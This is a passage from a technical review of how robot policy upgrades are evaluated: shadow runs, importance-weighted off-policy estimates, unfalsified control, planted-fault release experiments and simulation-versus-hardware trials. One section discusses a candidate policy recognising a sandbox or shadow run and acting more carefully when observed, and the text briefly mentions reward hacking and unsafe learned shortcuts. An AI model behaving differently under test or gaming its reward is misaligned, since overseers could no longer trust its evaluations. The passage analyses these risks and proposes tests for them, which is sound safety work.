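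Any candidate that halves the failures has to disagree with the component in control on at least 25 piles, and a shadow run doesn't record how the candidate's picks would have turned out on those piles. A larger improvement would require disagreeing on more piles, and the range would usually be wider. A shadow run is therefore better at confirming that a small repair has left the rest of the behaviour unchanged than at confirming that a new network is better overall.

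### Reweighting the log

Engineers can learn more about the actions on which the active version and the candidate differ if the active version sometimes chooses at random. Suppose every pile has a left and a right package. The active version takes the left one 80% of the time, while the candidate would take it 20%. In 1,000 logged picks, the arm succeeds with 720 of 800 left packages and 140 of 200 right ones, or 86% overall.

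To estimate the candidate's success rate, engineers weight each pick by the candidate's probability of choosing it, divided by the active version's probability. A left pick gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and a right pick gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted successes total 720 × 0.25 + 140 × 4 = 740, so the estimate is 74%. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation with importance weights. The method needs no simulator, and its estimates are right on average.

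For a whole run, engineers multiply the weights of all its picks, because earlier picks change the later piles. The product can become very large or very small. A run of 100 picks has a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, if each pick has a weight of 1.1, but only about 0.00003 if each has a weight of 0.9. If a few runs have most of the total weight, one more run with a large weight can change the estimate drastically.

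The problem grows as the versions differ more. If the active version chooses left 50% of the time and the candidate 55%, the ratios of 1.1 and 0.9 mostly cancel within a run. By a common rule of thumb, engineers need about 2.7 times as many 100-pick runs as they would with the candidate in control. For the versions that choose left 80% and 20% of the time, by the same rule, they need about 131,000 logged runs for every run under the candidate, even when each run has only ten picks.

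The method fails if the active version is deterministic, as many deployed components are. An active version that always takes the left package produces no data on right ones. If the candidate would have chosen differently at any point in a run, its probability of making the logged pick is zero, so the run gets a weight of zero and only runs in which the two versions agreed throughout count. The method requires what statisticians call overlap, which means that the active version must have some chance of taking any action the candidate might take.

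Engineers could create overlap between the two versions' choices by making the active version occasionally use its second choice. This may be acceptable for an arm that sorts parcels, but not for a car approaching a crossing. They could also apply a model that predicts outcomes to the candidate's choices, like the one that estimates pick success in Amazon's Robin fleet. The model would still have to extrapolate if the arm had never tried anything similar.

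### Ruling out a controller that has never acted

Recorded data can show how some simple controllers would have performed in a closed loop, even though they were never connected. Safonov and Tsao describe this method in *The Unfalsified Control Concept and Learning* (1997). They keep the recorded commands and work out what target the candidate controller would have needed to receive to produce them.

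Take a mobile robot whose controller sets the throttle *u* in proportion to the gap between the target speed *r* and the measured speed *y*, so that *u* = *K*(*r* − *y*). At some moment in the log, the speed is 0.8 metres per second and the throttle is 0.3. A candidate with *K* = 0.5 would have chosen this throttle if the target had been

*r* = *y* + *u*/*K* = 0.8 + 0.3/0.5 = 1.4 metres per second.

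Repeating the calculation for every moment gives the fictitious reference signal. *Controller Parameter Adaptation Algorithm Using Unfalsified Control Theory and Gradient Method* (Jun and Safonov, 2002) defines it as the hypothetical target that would have exactly reproduced the measured data with the candidate in control. With this target, the candidate would have given the same commands, and the robot would have moved the same way because the motors respond to the throttle identically whichever controller sets it. The log is therefore a valid closed-loop trial of the candidate, but for a different target from the one the robot had.

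If the robot must stay within 0.2 metres per second of any target it might receive, the data rule out this candidate, because the speed was 0.6 below the fictitious target. Safonov and Tsao call such a controller falsified. A candidate with *K* = 3 has a fictitious target of 0.9 at the same moment and passes. Engineers have applied the method to real design problems, including a missile autopilot and a two-link robot arm, both listed as examples on USC's *Unfalsified Control Theory* website.

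A candidate that passes may still be unsafe. Jun and Safonov accept that the method supports no claims about the machine's future behaviour. Whether a candidate passes also depends heavily on the performance criterion. In their simulations of one machine, they adjusted *K* automatically until the recorded data met the criterion. *K* rose to about 177 when the criterion added up past errors, but stopped at 2.77 when the criterion used only the current error.

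Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, show that a procedure that picks the controller with the best score on past data can pick a destabilising one. They simulated an unstable machine with two controllers, only one of which could stabilise it. The procedure started with the stabilising controller, but after five seconds the other had a better score, and the procedure switched to it for the next five. From a different starting state, the destabilising controller stayed active for 20 seconds, and the control signal rose above 7,000. *Simple controller design to achieve iso-damping robustness* (2024) notes a similar danger in a related tuning method and proposes a stability check on the recorded data before anyone installs the new controller.

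Most neural networks don't meet the method's conditions. The method requires running the controller backwards, so the recorded commands and measurements must determine a single target. According to Dehghani and colleagues, the earlier literature allows only linear controllers that respond immediately and have a stable inverse. Their own design relaxes the last two conditions but still requires linearity. A grasping network often receives only an image, with no target input, and many images lead to the same pick. A navigation network does receive a destination, but it might not have produced the recorded commands for any destination.

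*Advanced control based on Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) describes a related way to train neural networks, called the virtual-reference method. Engineers first choose how they want the whole closed loop to respond, then calculate the target that would have led to the recorded motion under that response. They train the network to give the recorded commands for that target, which avoids having to invert the network. *Robust data-driven model-reference control of linear perturbed systems via sliding mode generation* (2026) applies the same idea to linear systems. As a check on a finished candidate, however, the method would be informative only if the candidate nearly reproduced the recorded commands.

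### Which components a shadow run can judge

A shadow run is most informative about components whose outputs rarely change what the robot does next, or whose correct output becomes clear later in the log. Common components therefore rank roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest to judge.

| Component | What a shadow run can measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector | Missed and false detections on real images | Effects on the robot's behaviour |
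| Predictor of other people's or vehicles' movements | Forecast errors, once the movements have happened | Movements in response to different robot behaviour |
| Rarely triggered function, such as an emergency stop | False alarms and some missed emergencies | What would have happened after a stop |
| Planner | Rule violations, late outputs, disputed decisions | Most outcomes, including recovery from its own mistakes |
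| Low-level controller | Calculation time, commands outside the permitted range | Stability and accuracy |

People can compare a new detector with the active one by labelling the logged images and counting each version's errors. But the images come from places where the active version has taken the robot, and a detector that makes fewer errors may not make the robot perform better. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that detection scores may be only weakly related to planning. A missed parked car 80 metres away and a missed pedestrian 5 metres away each count as one error, but only the pedestrian requires immediate braking.

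A predictor needs no labelling, because the robot can compare each forecast with what happened two seconds later. An emergency stop almost never triggers, so a candidate version rarely disagrees with the active one, and the disagreement bound is tight. If the candidate would have stopped the robot but the robot continued without harm, the stop was probably unnecessary. A near miss is harder to classify, because the robot may have avoided harm by luck.

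A planner's decisions change the scene for many steps, and two good planners may often disagree. Driving surveys and benchmarks report large gaps between planners' scores on recordings and their results when they control the car. Low-level controllers are the hardest to judge when they are not in control, because they correct the machine many times a second and their success depends on how the machine responds to each correction. Their internal state can also drift when the robot doesn't carry out their commands. Tests based on the fictitious reference signal can rule out some simple controllers, but usually not learned ones.

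A component's place in the ranking depends on its connections as well as its type. Some detectors steer their own camera, for example by zooming in on an object they can't identify confidently. If the active version turns the camera left and the candidate would have turned it right, the log doesn't contain the images the candidate would have received. Such a detector is partly a controller, and a shadow run can't test it as well as one with a fixed camera. Engineers can work around this by recording a wide, high-resolution view and cropping it to the part each version would have chosen. This works for turning and zooming, but not if the detector also moves the camera to see behind an object.

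### People who would react differently

During a shadow run, people respond to the active version. If the candidate would drive a delivery robot closer to pedestrians, the log can't show whether they would step aside, stop or complain.

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, studied how much this matters for household robots that act without instructions. The robots learn a resident's routine and move objects to where the resident will need them. Researchers had usually tested such methods on recordings of people living without a robot. Patel and Chernova instead ran two published methods in three simulated households, where a language model played the user and decided whether to accept each robot action, undo it, or move the object somewhere more useful.

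F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when the robot makes wrong moves or misses useful ones. The method SLaTe-PRO scored 0.634 on recordings and 0.216 with the adapting user. Another method, STREAK, scored slightly higher on recordings, at 0.677, but only 0.002 with the adapting user. It created so much extra work that the user's net savings were −160% of their normal number of actions.

Reactions to the robot caused only part of the fall in scores. The scores were 0.264 and 0.296 with a scripted user, who followed the recorded routine but skipped tasks the robot had already done and fetched misplaced objects. Most of SLaTe-PRO's fall therefore happened without any deliberate reaction, while STREAK lost almost all of its remaining score when the user adapted. The researchers also retrained both methods every five days on data that included the robot's own mistakes, which may have lowered the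 scores further. The adapting user was a language model, so the size of the effect with real residents is unknown.

In a simple mathematical model of the drift, every error raises the chance of another by a fixed amount. If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each error, it reaches 100% after about 520 steps on average. The model is pessimistic because it assumes the robot never recovers, even with human intervention or retraining.

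Even a robot that makes no mistakes can change what people want. In Patel and Chernova's example, a busy resident always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. Once the robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the resident has time to make an omelette with vegetables, so the recorded breakfasts are a poor guide to what the resident needs. Patel and Chernova prove that evaluation on recordings can select the best robot behaviour if people's goals stay fixed, but may select a worse one if those goals change. Their simulated users hardly changed their goals, so the measured declines don't include this effect.

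### Whether a component could recognise the test

A candidate with memory could in principle detect a shadow run, because its commands don't affect what it observes. In a sandbox, its commands do have effects, but the textures, lighting and sensor noise may differ from those of a real camera. A network that processes one image at a time could use these differences to detect a sandbox, but it couldn't distinguish a shadow run from normal operation if both supplied the same images.

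A component that has information revealing a test won't necessarily use it to behave better. An ordinary grasping network has had no reason to learn a separate way of acting under observation. If its commands have no effect, it is more likely to give erratic outputs than to behave better. The concern is more plausible for a robot controlled by a large language model, which can reason about its circumstances. Researchers have found that language models can often tell test conversations from real ones, but no published experiment seems to have shown a robot policy recognising a sandbox or a shadow run and acting more carefully because of it.

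Engineers can test for this by giving the candidate the same simulated scenes with and without realistic camera noise and checking whether it takes more risks when the images look real. During limited activation, they can also stop the arm before selected picks and compare the candidate's choices with those it made for similar piles in the shadow run.

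## Experiments with deliberately faulty upgrades

Researchers can measure how many bad upgrades a release sequence stops only if they know beforehand which upgrades are bad, and the simplest way to know is to plant the faults. Qin and colleagues tested a whole sequence this way in April 2026, from the first checks of a candidate to its rollback. Their staged sequence activated no unsafe version, while immediate replacement often activated one. But staging also lost most of the improvement the upgrades offered, and the detection figures depend heavily on how the researchers built the faults.

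### The arm, the checks and the planted faults

The test uses a simulated arm with three skills: grasp, align and place. For each skill, the researchers wrote six benign candidates, such as ones that hold objects more stably or retry less often, and eight faulty ones. This gives 18 benign and 24 faulty candidates per seed. A seed is a number that fixes the random details of a run, such as where the objects lie.

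Each candidate first goes through four compatibility checks. The interface check compares its inputs, outputs, preconditions and required software with those of the active version. The rule check estimates how much of the candidate's possible behaviour the existing runtime rules cover. The behaviour check runs the candidate and compares its averages on measures such as success, retries and anomalies with the active version's. The recovery check tests whether the robot could still return to the old version, stop safely and recognise a failure.

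A failed interface check leads to rejection, and a gap in the rules leads to rejection or human review. A candidate with behaviour problems may go no further than the sandbox or the shadow run. A candidate with weak recovery may take control only if a rollback is prepared.

Each check gives a score from 0 to 1. This early screening accepted all 18 benign candidates and blocked 18 of the 24 faulty ones:

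| Planted fault | Lowest score | Threshold | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | 0.50 (interface) | 0.95 | 6 of 6 |
| Wider permissions | 0.83 (rules) | 0.90 | 6 of 6 |
| Worse behaviour | 0.78 (behaviour) | 0.85 | 6 of 6 |
| Mild decline on several checks | 0.92 (behaviour) | 0.85 | 0 of 6 |

The first two groups of faults are visible in the manifests, so the software caught half of all the faults without running anything. The last group does not match the paper's description of the experiment, which lists candidates with weakened recovery instead. No candidate scored below 0.97 on recovery in the published results, so the recovery check blocked nothing. The scores are identical for all three skills because the researchers applied the same eight faults to each, so the detection rate of 75% amounts to six fault designs out of eight.

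Qin and colleagues raise an obvious objection to their own experiments, which is that they defined four checks and then built faults to match them. They reply that they deliberately placed the mild faults close to the acceptance threshold, and that the screening missed some faults, so the faults can't all have been trivial to detect.

These replies only partly answer the objection, because even the mild faults were easy to separate from the benign candidates. On a combined scale, every benign candidate scored at least 0.997 and every faulty one at most 0.963. When the researchers made all four thresholds 10% stricter, the screening blocked all 24 faulty candidates and still no benign ones. When they loosened the thresholds by 10%, it blocked only 37.5% of the faulty candidates. Real upgrades are unlikely to leave such a clear gap, and without one, a threshold that catches more faults will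 also reject more good candidates. Qin and colleagues agree that faults arising from real training would make a stronger test. One example is reward hacking, in which a network learns to collect reward without doing the task properly.

### Immediate replacement against staging

The main experiment compares three strategies over repeated rounds of upgrades. One keeps the original skills, one activates every candidate immediately, and one uses the staged sequence. These are the averages for the last round:

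| | No upgrades | Immediate replacement | Staged sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activation | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Episodes that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

Unsafe activation is the share of activated candidates that led to unsafe behaviour. The difference between 60% and 0% is statistically clear (p = 0.003). The 60% has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, which is possible only if every run scored either 0% or 100%, so the last round was unsafe in nine of the 15 runs. Faulty candidates made up 57% of the pool, so a strategy that activates whatever comes next would be expected to give roughly this result. A strategy that at least scores candidates on stored data first would be a more realistic comparison, but the experiment did not include one.

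Task success was 5.5 percentage points higher with immediate replacement than with staging. With 15 runs, the difference is not significant (p = 0.094), and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of staging ranges from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 0.6. Qin and colleagues still consider a modest reduction from staging likely and estimate that confirming it would take 25 to 30 runs.

Compared with never upgrading, immediate replacement improved performance by 7.4 points on average, and the staged sequence improved it by 1.9. Staging therefore kept about a quarter of the average gain, although the paper concludes that it preserves most of the benefit of upgrading.

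One likely reason is that the complete sequence rejects many good candidates, but the paper uses the term "false accept rate" inconsistently, which makes the evidence hard to read. The paper's formula defines the rate as the share of faulty candidates that the system activates, while the screening results use the same term for the rejection of benign candidates. A later experiment gives rates of 54.4% under the rules for simulation, 58.9% under those for a real robot and 64.4% under those for a space shared with people. These can't be the shares of faulty candidates activated, because the system reportedly intercepted every faulty candidate in that experiment. They do match 49, 53 and 58 of the 90 benign candidates in five runs. If they are rejection rates for benign candidates, the system rejected more than half of the good upgrades in every setting.

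The numbers of runs and rounds also vary within the paper. Its description of the method gives five seeds and eight rounds per skill, while the main results come from 15 seeds and six rounds. In a separate comparison with five seeds, immediate replacement has an unsafe activation rate of 40% instead of 60%. Staging still has an advantage despite these differences, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

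### What the sandbox and the shadow run each found

Of all the regressions that the two stages detected, the sandbox found 60%, and the other 40% appeared only in the shadow run. The average counts per seed were:

| Regression | Found in the sandbox | Found only in the shadow run |
|---|---|---|
| Drift towards breaking runtime rules | 24 | 17 |
| Stalls that ran out of time | 18 | about 7 |
| Weaker recovery | 6 | 0 |
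| Unstable retries | 0 | 8 |

The paper doesn't state the number of additional stalls, but the 60:40 split implies about seven. The counts refer to individual detections, since 42 candidates produced about 80 detections. They exclude any regression that both stages missed. Qin and colleagues define a measure that would help here, the share of regressions after activation that were already visible in the shadow run, but report no value for it.

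The "live" inputs in the shadow run also came from a simulator. Qin and colleagues suggest that candidates behaved differently in the shadow run because of the stream of inputs, the asynchronous timing or the richer task context. Unstable retries appeared only in the shadow run, and the researchers attribute them to the timing. Their sandbox can disturb timing, so it might have found the retry problems too if it had been set up with the same delays. A pure shadow run on a physical arm can't count retries. The 40% is therefore evidence for testing under realistic timing, but it doesn't predict what a shadow run on a real robot would find.

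The simulation may even have been simpler than the description suggests. The paper reports 89 milliseconds for one seed of the three-way comparison, whereas checking a single candidate in the physics simulator takes 2 to 5 seconds. If the published results came from runs like the timed one, the arm's contact with objects probably had little effect on them.

Qin and colleagues say they used simulation because it lets them know the true answer for every fault, repeat the experiment many times and exclude differences between machines. They also call the lack of hardware a significant limitation for a paper about safe deployment. They expect late commands on a real arm to change a candidate's behaviour in ways the simulation doesn't show. As a next step, they propose a small trial with one skill and two or three candidates.

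### Removing one stage at a time

To estimate what each stage contributes, the researchers left out one at a time:

| Left out | Faulty candidates detected | Faulty candidates activated | Unsafe activation | Successful rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 79.6% |
| Recovery check | 70.8% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 58.3% |
| Shadow run | 66.7% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 74.1% |
| Rollback | 75.0% | 0% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
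| Monitoring after activation | 62.5% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 52.1% |
| Sandbox test | 58.3% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 66.7% |
| Everything except the interface and rule checks | 50.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 41.7% |

Without the shadow run, the rate of unsafe activation rose from 0% to 6.2%, while task success hardly changed. Without the sandbox test, it rose twice as much. Removing the sandbox test did more harm to detection and led to more unsafe activations than removing monitoring did, and removing the rollback stage did far more harm to rollbacks. These results contradict the paper's claim that the loss of monitoring was the most damaging on all measures.

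Only the first row comes from running the experiment. For the other six, the researchers switched off a stage in the decision logic and recalculated the outcomes from the logs of the complete sequence. This is reasonable if each stage only filters what the previous one lets through, but it misses any change in behaviour that removing a stage would cause. They report rerunning two of the versions, one without the shadow run and one without monitoring, and finding that the results differed from the calculated ones by less than 2 percentage points. Yet they list reruns of the same two versions as future work in their limitations section.

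The detection column also conflicts with the paper's statement that the later stages caught the six mild faults that passed the early screening. If they did, detection for the complete sequence should be 100%, because the measure includes faults that the system intercepts or rolls back later. The table gives 75%, the same as for the early screening alone. But the column can't cover only the early screening either, because the figure drops when the shadow run is left out.

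In every row, the shares of faulty candidates detected and activated add up to 75%, which leaves six of the 24 faulty candidates neither detected nor activated. The last row has no sandbox, shadow run or monitoring to hold these six back, so they should have counted as activated. The most plausible explanation is that the calculation left out the six mild faults. The experiment with different settings, where detection was 100%, supports this explanation. If it is correct, the table understates both what the complete sequence catches and how much harm results from removing stages.

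The rollback figures come from a separate test. After activating upgraded skills, the researchers added sensor noise, actuator delays, unfamiliar object positions, or all three, and then triggered rollbacks. About 191 of 240 attempts restored a safe working state. Success rates varied only between 78% and 82% across the disturbances, and the combination was no harder to recover from than sensor noise alone. About one rollback in five failed even though the simulator can reset the arm instantly, which no real robot can do.

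### A grasp that presses 40% harder

The grasp upgrade in the paper's main example uses 40% more force and skips an alignment check. This example shows how a candidate could pass every check of individual actions and still be a bad replacement.

The new version would look better in a canary release that monitors only speed and failed grasps, since it improves both. The behaviour check also compares anomalies. In a sandbox test with 100 grasps per version, engineers would expect about five anomalies from the old version and 18 from the new one, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. The new version would also score worse on the recovery check.

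One of the mild planted faults raises the anomaly rate by 4 percentage points, just under the 5-point rise that triggers the behaviour check. From the same starting rate, 100 grasps would produce about nine anomalies instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Qin and colleagues use the example to argue that the usual deployment tools for web services would miss this kind of fault. That is true if the tools track only their normal measures, but an engineer could add an anomaly count to a canary release. It is harder to build a simulator in which a tighter grip has realistic effects. If the simulated boxes never crumple, the extra force causes no anomalies, and the sandbox test shows only the higher success rate.

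The paper also states that six of its 24 faulty candidates had exactly this pattern, but the published scores don't support this. The six candidates with clearly worse behaviour have perfect recovery scores, and the six that declined on both measures declined so little that they passed. The argument in the example is sound, but the experiment doesn't seem to have tested it.

### Other planted faults and related designs

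Some faults arise from training itself. In the companion paper *Learning Without Losing Identity*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated arm's skills a reward bonus for finishing a task in less than 60% of the normal time. This encouraged shortcuts that used too much force or crossed forbidden areas. Unsafe actions occurred in 11.8% of episodes without runtime rules and in none with them. The paper also describes a gate that tests each new version on tasks reserved for that purpose, but this experiment measured only the rules, so it doesn't show whether the gate would have rejected a skill that had learned dangerous shortcuts.

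*Self-Regression-Test* (2026) reports a larger test of planted faults in agents that keep revising their own skills. It used 300 harmful updates and 300 harmless or useful ones, none of which the researchers had used to create or repair the tests. The method missed 11% of the harmful updates and wrongly rolled back 8% of the others. These rates are more informative than a perfect score on eight fault designs, although the tests use reworded text inputs and don't involve physical contact.

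A check that treats past behaviour as correct can block repairs. To test this, the same researchers recorded the outputs of 60 faulty skills as if someone had verified them, and the method then blocked 31% of correct repairs. Letting it retire old test conditions reduced this to 8%, while missed regressions rose by only one percentage point. Engineers run the same risk when they compare a robot skill that corrects an old mistake with the active version.

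Planting faults in a single skill also doesn't test whether an upgrade damages a different one. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) addresses this for a robot policy that performs many skills. The system retrains every candidate from the same base network, so a new version can lose a skill that an earlier update had added. For a fixed number of trials, the robot tries the candidate first on the skills it is meant to improve, and falls back on the active version or a scripted motion if necessary. The system also rechecks skills from earlier updates, and keeps the old version if the candidate fails either check. After each decision, it updates the robot's stored advice, because an old note that the network can't grasp a certain object might stop the robot from ever discovering that the new version can.

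Two further simulation studies from the team behind the staged sequence test the systems around an upgrade. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 scenarios in simulated homes. In 25 of them, a skill's version or permissions change in the middle of a task, and the robot has to detect the change and check whether its plan is still allowed. A planner with a built-in version checker detected every change and broke no permissions, but completed only 80% of the tasks. A planner designed only to complete tasks finished all of them, but detected 40% of the changes and broke the new permissions in half the cases. The first planner's perfect detection is not surprising, since it was the only one of the four tested that had a component for detecting changes. The benchmark does not measure whether the upgrade itself is any good.

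The other study, *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026), concerns certification. A safety certificate may refer to a digital fingerprint of the robot's software, which normally changes with every update. Qin, Boukhers and colleagues calculate the fingerprint from the names of the skills and some fixed settings, without the version numbers. The fingerprint stayed the same through 100 canary releases on a simulated arm. They also crashed the monitoring software during 50 releases, and the system returned to the old version every time. When they removed the recovery code, the new version remained provisionally active in all 50 cases.

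According to the paper, behaviour can change while the fingerprint stays the same. The grasp that presses 40% harder would keep its certificate. Each canary release also had only five grasps. At an anomaly rate of 18%, five grasps would show no anomaly 37% of the time.

*RoboLineage* (2026) is the study here that clearly includes real hardware. It describes a system that records which trials were used to train a robot policy, how the trained version performed, and why the team deployed it, held it back or returned to an earlier version. The researchers used three kinds of robot, each with a different learning method. Language-model agents reviewed 500 recorded trials and accepted about four of the 194 that human experts had rejected as training data. On eight tasks, policies trained on the system's selection succeeded in 92.7% of trials, compared with 93.1% for policies trained on an expert's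 selection.

In two further tasks, the system used its records of earlier rounds to choose what data to collect next. After three rounds, its success rate at stacking cubes had risen from 25% to 83.3%, while a version without those records reached 70%. But the researchers planted no faulty upgrades and didn't test the deployment decisions separately, so the hardware trials don't show how often the system would have stopped a bad version.

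## Trials of the same robot policies in simulation and on hardware

Qin and colleagues tested their planted faults only in simulation, so their results depend on how realistic their simulator was. Five studies from 2026 checked simulators by running the same robot-arm policies on the same tasks in simulation and on hardware. When the studies compared several policies, the simulators mostly ranked them correctly by task success, but the simulated success rates often differed from the real ones by 10 to 30 percentage points. One study also compared how often the robots broke safety rules, and found no relation between the simulated and real rates.

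### How a paired trial works

For *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. The tasks were to put household objects in a bin, place one object next to another or between two others, and move one in a given direction. For each of 45 layouts, Hickok overlaid the outlines of the simulated objects on the real overhead camera's view, so that the real objects could go in the same places. Each policy then attempted every layout once in the simulator and once on the arm, under the same success rules and time limit.

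The real trials also have to be comparable with each other. Equipment can drift over a long session, so Hickok alternated the four learned policies in blocks instead of finishing one before starting the next. Hickok also compared the camera view with a reference image before every run. Over 225 real runs, the camera moved at most 2.6 pixels.

To isolate the simulator's effect, the same trained network has to run in simulation and on hardware. In a separate experiment, Hickok trained one copy of GR00T N1.6, an open robot policy from NVIDIA, on real recordings and tested it on the arm, then trained another copy on simulated recordings and tested it in the simulator. The first copy succeeded in 61% of 906 matched episodes and the second in 45%. Mostly the same tasks and objects were difficult for both. Because the copies differed in their training as well as in where they ran, the experiment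 can't show how much of the 16-point gap came from the simulator.

The simulated and real tasks also have to match. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones through a shared interface, so at least 24 of the simulated tasks have no real counterpart. If a policy ranked higher in one set than in the other, the cause might be the choice of tasks rather than the simulator.

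### Correlation and rank violation

Most paired studies summarise their results with two measures. The Pearson correlation, *r*, shows how closely the simulated and real rates follow a straight line. If *x* is a simulated rate, *y* the matching real rate, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their averages, then

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²).

It is 1 if all the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 if there is no linear relation.

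The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures errors in the simulator's ranking of policies. For each policy, researchers find the other policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it. They record the largest difference in real success rate between the policy and any of these, or zero if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these numbers over all policies. A reversed pair therefore adds little if the two policies are nearly equal on the real robot.

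Neither measure tests whether the simulated rates are correct. Suppose engineers run three versions of the warehouse arm's network in two simulators:

| | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Version B | 80% | 45% | 90% |
| Version C | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1 | 0.5 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.067 |

Simulator 1 has perfect scores on both measures, although each of its success rates is 30 to 40 points too low. It also halves the differences between versions, so engineers would need more runs to detect them. Simulator 2's rates are off by at most 10 points, but it ranks A and B in the wrong order, which gives an MMRV of (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3. Simulator 1 is the better choice if the candidate must beat the active version to pass the activation gate. If the gate requires a success rate of at least 75%, Simulator 2's rates lead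 to the correct decision for all three versions, while all three would fail on Simulator 1's rates.

A simulator is less likely to rank policies correctly by chance when there are more of them. A random ranking would put three policies in the right order one time in six, but five policies only one time in 120.

### Success carries over to the robot, but violation rates do not

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested safety separately from success. It used rules for 200 simulated household tasks written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about events over time, such as never dropping an object or not lifting a jar until its lid is closed. Software turns each rule into a small state machine that checks object positions and contacts at every step. The software records violations without stopping the run, so a robot can complete its task and still count as unsafe. In the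 main simulated tests, between 6% and 21% of each fine-tuned policy's successful runs broke a rule.

For the paired trial, the researchers used a Franka arm and three policies that they had fine-tuned on simulated demonstrations. Two of the policies, π0 and its successor π0.5, come from the company Physical Intelligence, and the third was GR00T N1.6. In the clutter task, the arm had to fetch an object from among crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In the cabinet task, it had to open a drawer and clear the drawer's path without knocking anything over. The researchers ran each task in its ordinary form and in a changed form, with a differently coloured target or with the objects moved. Three policies, two tasks and two forms make 12 combinations, each with 30 simulated and 30 real runs. The totals below are sums of the published counts:

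| | Simulation | Robot | Correlation over the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 131 of 360 | 134 of 360 | 0.91 |
| Successful runs without a violation | 127 of 360 | 102 of 360 | 0.88 |
| Runs with a violation | 46 of 360 | 123 of 360 | 0.09 |

The simulator estimated task success well and ranked the three policies correctly by safe success in both tasks and both forms. But the robot broke the rules almost three times as often as the simulator predicted. Among the successful runs, 4 of 131 in simulation included a violation, compared with 32 of 134 on the robot.

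The simulator was also wrong about when violations would occur. These are the numbers of runs with a violation, out of 30, in simulation and on the robot:

| | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, ordinary | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Clutter, changed | 0 / 17 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 16 |
| Cabinet, ordinary | 6 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 12 / 21 |
| Cabinet, changed | 4 / 19 | 6 / 14 | 9 / 4 |

In the changed clutter task, none of the 90 simulated runs broke a rule, but 53 of the 90 real runs did. More simulated runs would probably not have revealed these violations, since four fine-tuned policies completed 3,300 simulated clutter runs in the main tests without any. The simulated tableware may have been too stable, or the test for a toppled object too lenient.

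In the changed cabinet task, the simulator predicted the fewest violations for π0.5 and the most for GR00T, exactly reversing the policies' order on hardware. GR00T may have had the fewest violations on the real table because it often didn't reach the objects, and so couldn't knock them over. Of its 30 runs there, 25 ended with neither success nor a violation.

The trial has several weaknesses. Peng and colleagues matched the real scenes to the simulated ones only approximately, and a person judged the real runs while software judged the simulated ones. A stricter human judge could explain some of the extra violations, but probably not why they rose from 4 to 53 when the clutter task changed. Each task also had only one real scene, so the 30 repetitions mainly show how much each policy's behaviour varies in that scene. Finally, the correlations are imprecise because they are based on only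 12 combinations. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 0.6 for the violation correlation of 0.09, and from about 0.6 to 0.97 for the safe-success correlation of 0.88. A moderate relation between simulated and real violations is still possible, but it is very likely weaker than the relation for safe success.

The types of violation carried over from simulation to hardware better than their frequency. In both settings, GR00T sometimes knocked over an object before opening the drawer. Engineers can therefore use a sandbox test to learn how a candidate might break a rule, even if they can't trust the number of violations. When a test shows no violations, as in the clutter task, the real robot may still break the rules often.

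### Simulated rates that are too high

Hickok compared five systems on the 45 layouts. Four were learned policies, which Hickok had fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was an agent based on the language model GPT-6.1 Sol. The agent writes code to move the arm and leaves the grasping to Galaxea 0.5, one of the four learned policies.

| | Simulation | Robot | Gap in percentage points |
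|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 9 |

The policies rank in the same order in simulation and on the real arm, so the MMRV is zero, and the correlation is 0.90. However, the last two policies, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, were only one success apart on the real arm. If π0.5 had failed on two more layouts, the simulator's ranking would have been wrong. The confidence interval for the MMRV extends to 0.169, which reflects this uncertainty. The simulator also greatly exaggerated π0.5's lead over MolmoAct2, which was 24 points in simulation, with twice as many successes, but only 2 points on the real arm.

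The policies succeeded more often in simulation partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and a run failed if the bin moved more than half an inch. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated runs but in only three of nine real ones. In the simulator, Hickok had also shrunk many of the larger objects to between 70% and 90% of their real size. A policy had different results on the same layout in 67 cases, and in 57 of those it succeeded in simulation but failed on the arm.

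The simulated and real trials also both excluded delays from slow computation, so comparing them couldn't show how those delays affect success. The simulator paused and the real arm held still while the language model was working, and the time limit counted only control steps. The agent's median real run took 197 seconds, compared with 38 for Galaxea 0.5 alone. An arm beside a moving conveyor belt couldn't wait that long, so the agent's real success rate of 64% might not apply there.

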